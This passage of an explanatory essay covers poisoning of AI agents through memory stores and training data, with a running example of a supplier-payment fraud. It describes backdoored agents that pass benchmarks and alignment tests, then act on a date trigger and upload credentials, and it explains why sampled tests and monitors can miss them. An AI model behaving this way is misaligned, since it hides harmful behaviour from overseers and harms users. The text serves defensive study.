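An operator that doesn't yet know which kind of poisoning it faces should stop the agent from making payments, because that limits the damage in either case. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) sorts its diagnostic criteria by the layers of an AI system, which suits an investigation into where a fault lies.

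### When a second opinion helps

An accountant who doubts the account number might ask another assistant. How much its agreement is worth depends on this ratio:

P(second assistant agrees | number is right) / P(second assistant agrees | number is wrong)

If the second assistant has the same weights and reads the same store, it will probably agree in both cases, so the ratio is about 1 and the accountant learns almost nothing from its agreement.

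Asking the same model with the store switched off can expose a bad memory, as in the investigator's test. If the number disappears, the note could still be true, because the supplier's real number would also disappear if it was only in the store. With the store still off, the accountant has to give the model other evidence, such as the signed contract, and ask which number the contract supports.

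If the thief's number is in the weights, the fresh copy may repeat it, and its agreement confirms nothing.

A model from another developer is unlikely to have learned the thief's account number from this company's documents, but it is also unlikely to have learned the real one. A second model can help read the evidence for a private fact like this, but the evidence is still needed.

### Thompson's compiler

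Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the general problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs.

Thompson first changed a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the login program's source code would find nothing wrong, but the change was still visible in the compiler's source code. He therefore added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself. Once he had built this compiler, he could delete both changes from its source code. Anyone who then used it to build a new compiler from the clean source code would get another compromised one.

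Reading a program's source code therefore can't show that the program is safe if the tool that translates the code is compromised. Thompson argued that the same problem applies to other tools that handle programs, down to the code built into the hardware.

A company could make a similar mistake by using its poisoned assistant to check training documents for the next model. The assistant might mark documents that contain the real account number as wrong and approve those that contain the thief's. The same risk arises if the assistant writes the safety tests or grades the new model's answers. But Thompson designed his compiler to reproduce the flaw every time, while a poisoned model may or may not pass on its flaw.

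In 2005, David A. Wheeler published an answer to Thompson that uses an unrelated compiler. The investigator uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If the build process is exactly repeatable, the result should match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from its own source code. The unrelated compiler can have other faults, as long as it doesn't have the same hidden trick.

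Language models don't allow such an exact comparison. Two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights, and in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, runs on the same mixture of data differed enormously in how well the backdoor worked. An investigator can compare how two models behave, but only on the inputs she tries. Wheeler's method still suggests that when choosing a checker, it matters more that its faults differ from the model's than that it has none.

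### Faults that different models share

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers.

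Suppose a second model repeats the first one's answer 90 per cent of the time when that answer is right. When the first model is wrong, suppose the second is also wrong half the time, and that 60 per cent of those shared failures are the same wrong answer. The second model then repeats a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 3 (90 divided by 30), compared with 190 for the phone call to the supplier.

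Nobody planted those mistakes, so similar mistakes on test questions don't show how often models share a backdoor. Poisoned web pages could still affect several developers at once, because many developers train on the same public collections.

One model can also pass a fault to another through the training data it generates. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain sequence, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although the training data never mentioned animals. A general tendency to give harmful answers passed between models in the same way.

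The hidden transfer generally failed when the two models had different starting weights. A replacement model from an unrelated family should therefore be safer than another version of the poisoned model, at least against this kind of transfer. It would not protect against a false claim that appears openly in the training data. If the poisoned assistant wrote sample invoices with the thief's account number, any model trained on them could learn that number. The harmful actions that Boisvert and colleagues passed on through recordings of an agent's work were also visible in the training data.

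### Grounds for relying on the agent again

After a memory attack, the company can start again with a clean store in which every entry has a known origin. OWASP has a free tool for this, Agent Memory Guard. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, it combines snapshots and rollback with a record of the type of source behind each entry. The tool's developer tested it on 40 hand-picked attack texts, which are too few to show how it would handle new ones.

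An entry can be false even when its origin is known, since the finance department can make mistakes too. An attacker who can write to the store may also be able to alter the record of origins. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that they rarely reported records that would reveal tampering. They found no benchmark that tested the whole chain from an agent's sources to its actions. Even a clean store provides no evidence about whether the model's weights were poisoned in training.

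Poisoning is harder to rule out in an agent's weights than in its memory because the company has to rely on indirect evidence. With a record of the training data, an investigator can look for known bad documents and identify which models were trained on them. But the record can't prove that the investigator has recognised every false document, or that the developer trained the model on exactly the data listed.

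Outside tests don't rely on the developer's reports, but they can miss a backdoor completely. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their poisoned agents on 18 standard benchmarks. The larger agents' average scores stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's, and alignment tests didn't distinguish poisoned agents from clean ones. The trigger was a date in a chosen year, so an agent could pass every test and work normally for months until that year began. By then, its users might have stopped reviewing its actions.

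Testing more requests may not help. If one ordinary request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 300 has about a 3 per cent chance of including it.

The operator can instead check each action before the agent carries it out, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. A monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues built caught every harmful action in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. But every harmful action was the same upload of credentials, which the user hadn't requested. A payment to the thief would be harder to catch, because the user did ask the assistant to pay the supplier and only the account number is wrong.

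A replacement model may also have poisoned weights, particularly if the company fine-tunes it on the same documents or on text the old model wrote. It also needs a memory store that the old model hasn't written to, or one that somebody has checked.

### Vouching for an agent and vouching for a claim

A sound agent can pass on a false claim. Suppose the office assistant copies account numbers correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the number in the email has a 0.65 probability of being right. The probability that the payments agent receives the right number is then about 0.64. If the payments agent used the assistant's 99 per cent accuracy as its confidence in the number, it would be just confident enough to pay.

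Security checks on messages between agents don't solve this problem. OWASP (2025) warns of forged messages that misdirect whole groups of agents, and a digital signature can stop those by proving that a message came from the office assistant. But the signature can't show whether the assistant got the number from the finance department or from a stranger.

A poisoned agent can also pass on a true claim. If the assistant forwards a contract the supplier signed, the payments agent can check the signature without trusting the assistant. Learning that the assistant was compromised is therefore a reason to recheck what it passed on, but not evidence that any particular claim is false.

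Agents should pass on each claim with its original source and the date of its last independent check. Bhardwaj's system records which agent wrote each memory, how it connected, its trust score at the time and every later change. An investigator could use these records to find everything the office assistant wrote to the shared store. But the records don't identify the email that the account number came from, so she would have to recheck all the assistant's entries or trace the email some other way.

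Corrections have to reach every agent that received the claim, including any that the payments agent told. OWASP lists failures that spread through automated systems as a separate risk, called Cascading Failures. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that how developers design memory and delegation between agents can contain a weakness or amplify it.

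### OWASP's categories and advice

OWASP lists the two kinds of poisoning separately. Memory poisoning belongs to ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (OWASP, December 2025). Training data poisoning is part of Data and Model Poisoning in the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (OWASP, August 2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* lists Data and Model Poisoning as LLM05:2026, down from fourth place to fifth. OWASP's LLM list now also covers persistence in memory under its top risk, prompt injection, so one attack on an agent's memory can fall into two categories.

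OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, the entry in the previous edition, advises developers to track where training data came from and how it changed, vet suppliers, keep versions of datasets and compare the model's answers with trusted sources. Versioned datasets would help the company in the supplier story find when the false documents arrived. The entry also recommends watching the training error for signs of poisoning, but in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments the training error did not show whether the model had learned a backdoor.

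Another recommendation is to keep information from users in a searchable database, so that developers can correct it without retraining the model. This makes a false claim much easier to remove, but it also puts the claim in the kind of store that memory poisoning targets. A company that does this also needs the protections against memory poisoning.

Velida quotes several of those protections from ASI06, including scanning new entries before the agent saves them, keeping users' memories separate, accepting only authenticated and curated sources, and requiring a source for every entry. Another is to stop an agent from automatically saving its own output as trusted memory, which would prevent a record of paying the thief from being used as evidence that his account number is correct. Scanning is the weakest of these protections against a plausible false sentence like the one in the supplier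 email.

For saved routines, OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends protecting an agent's plans and templates against alteration and checking each generated plan against policy before it runs. Checking against a policy that forbids taking account numbers from email would catch the bad invoice routine, whether it came from a poisoned session or the model's training.

The 2026 list also moved Excessive Agency, the risk of giving an AI system more power to act than it should have, from sixth place to third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, advises organisations to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. For example, the company could let the assistant prepare payments but have the payment system reject any account the finance department hasn't approved. The thief would then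 have to deceive the finance department as well, whether his account number was in a note or in the weights.
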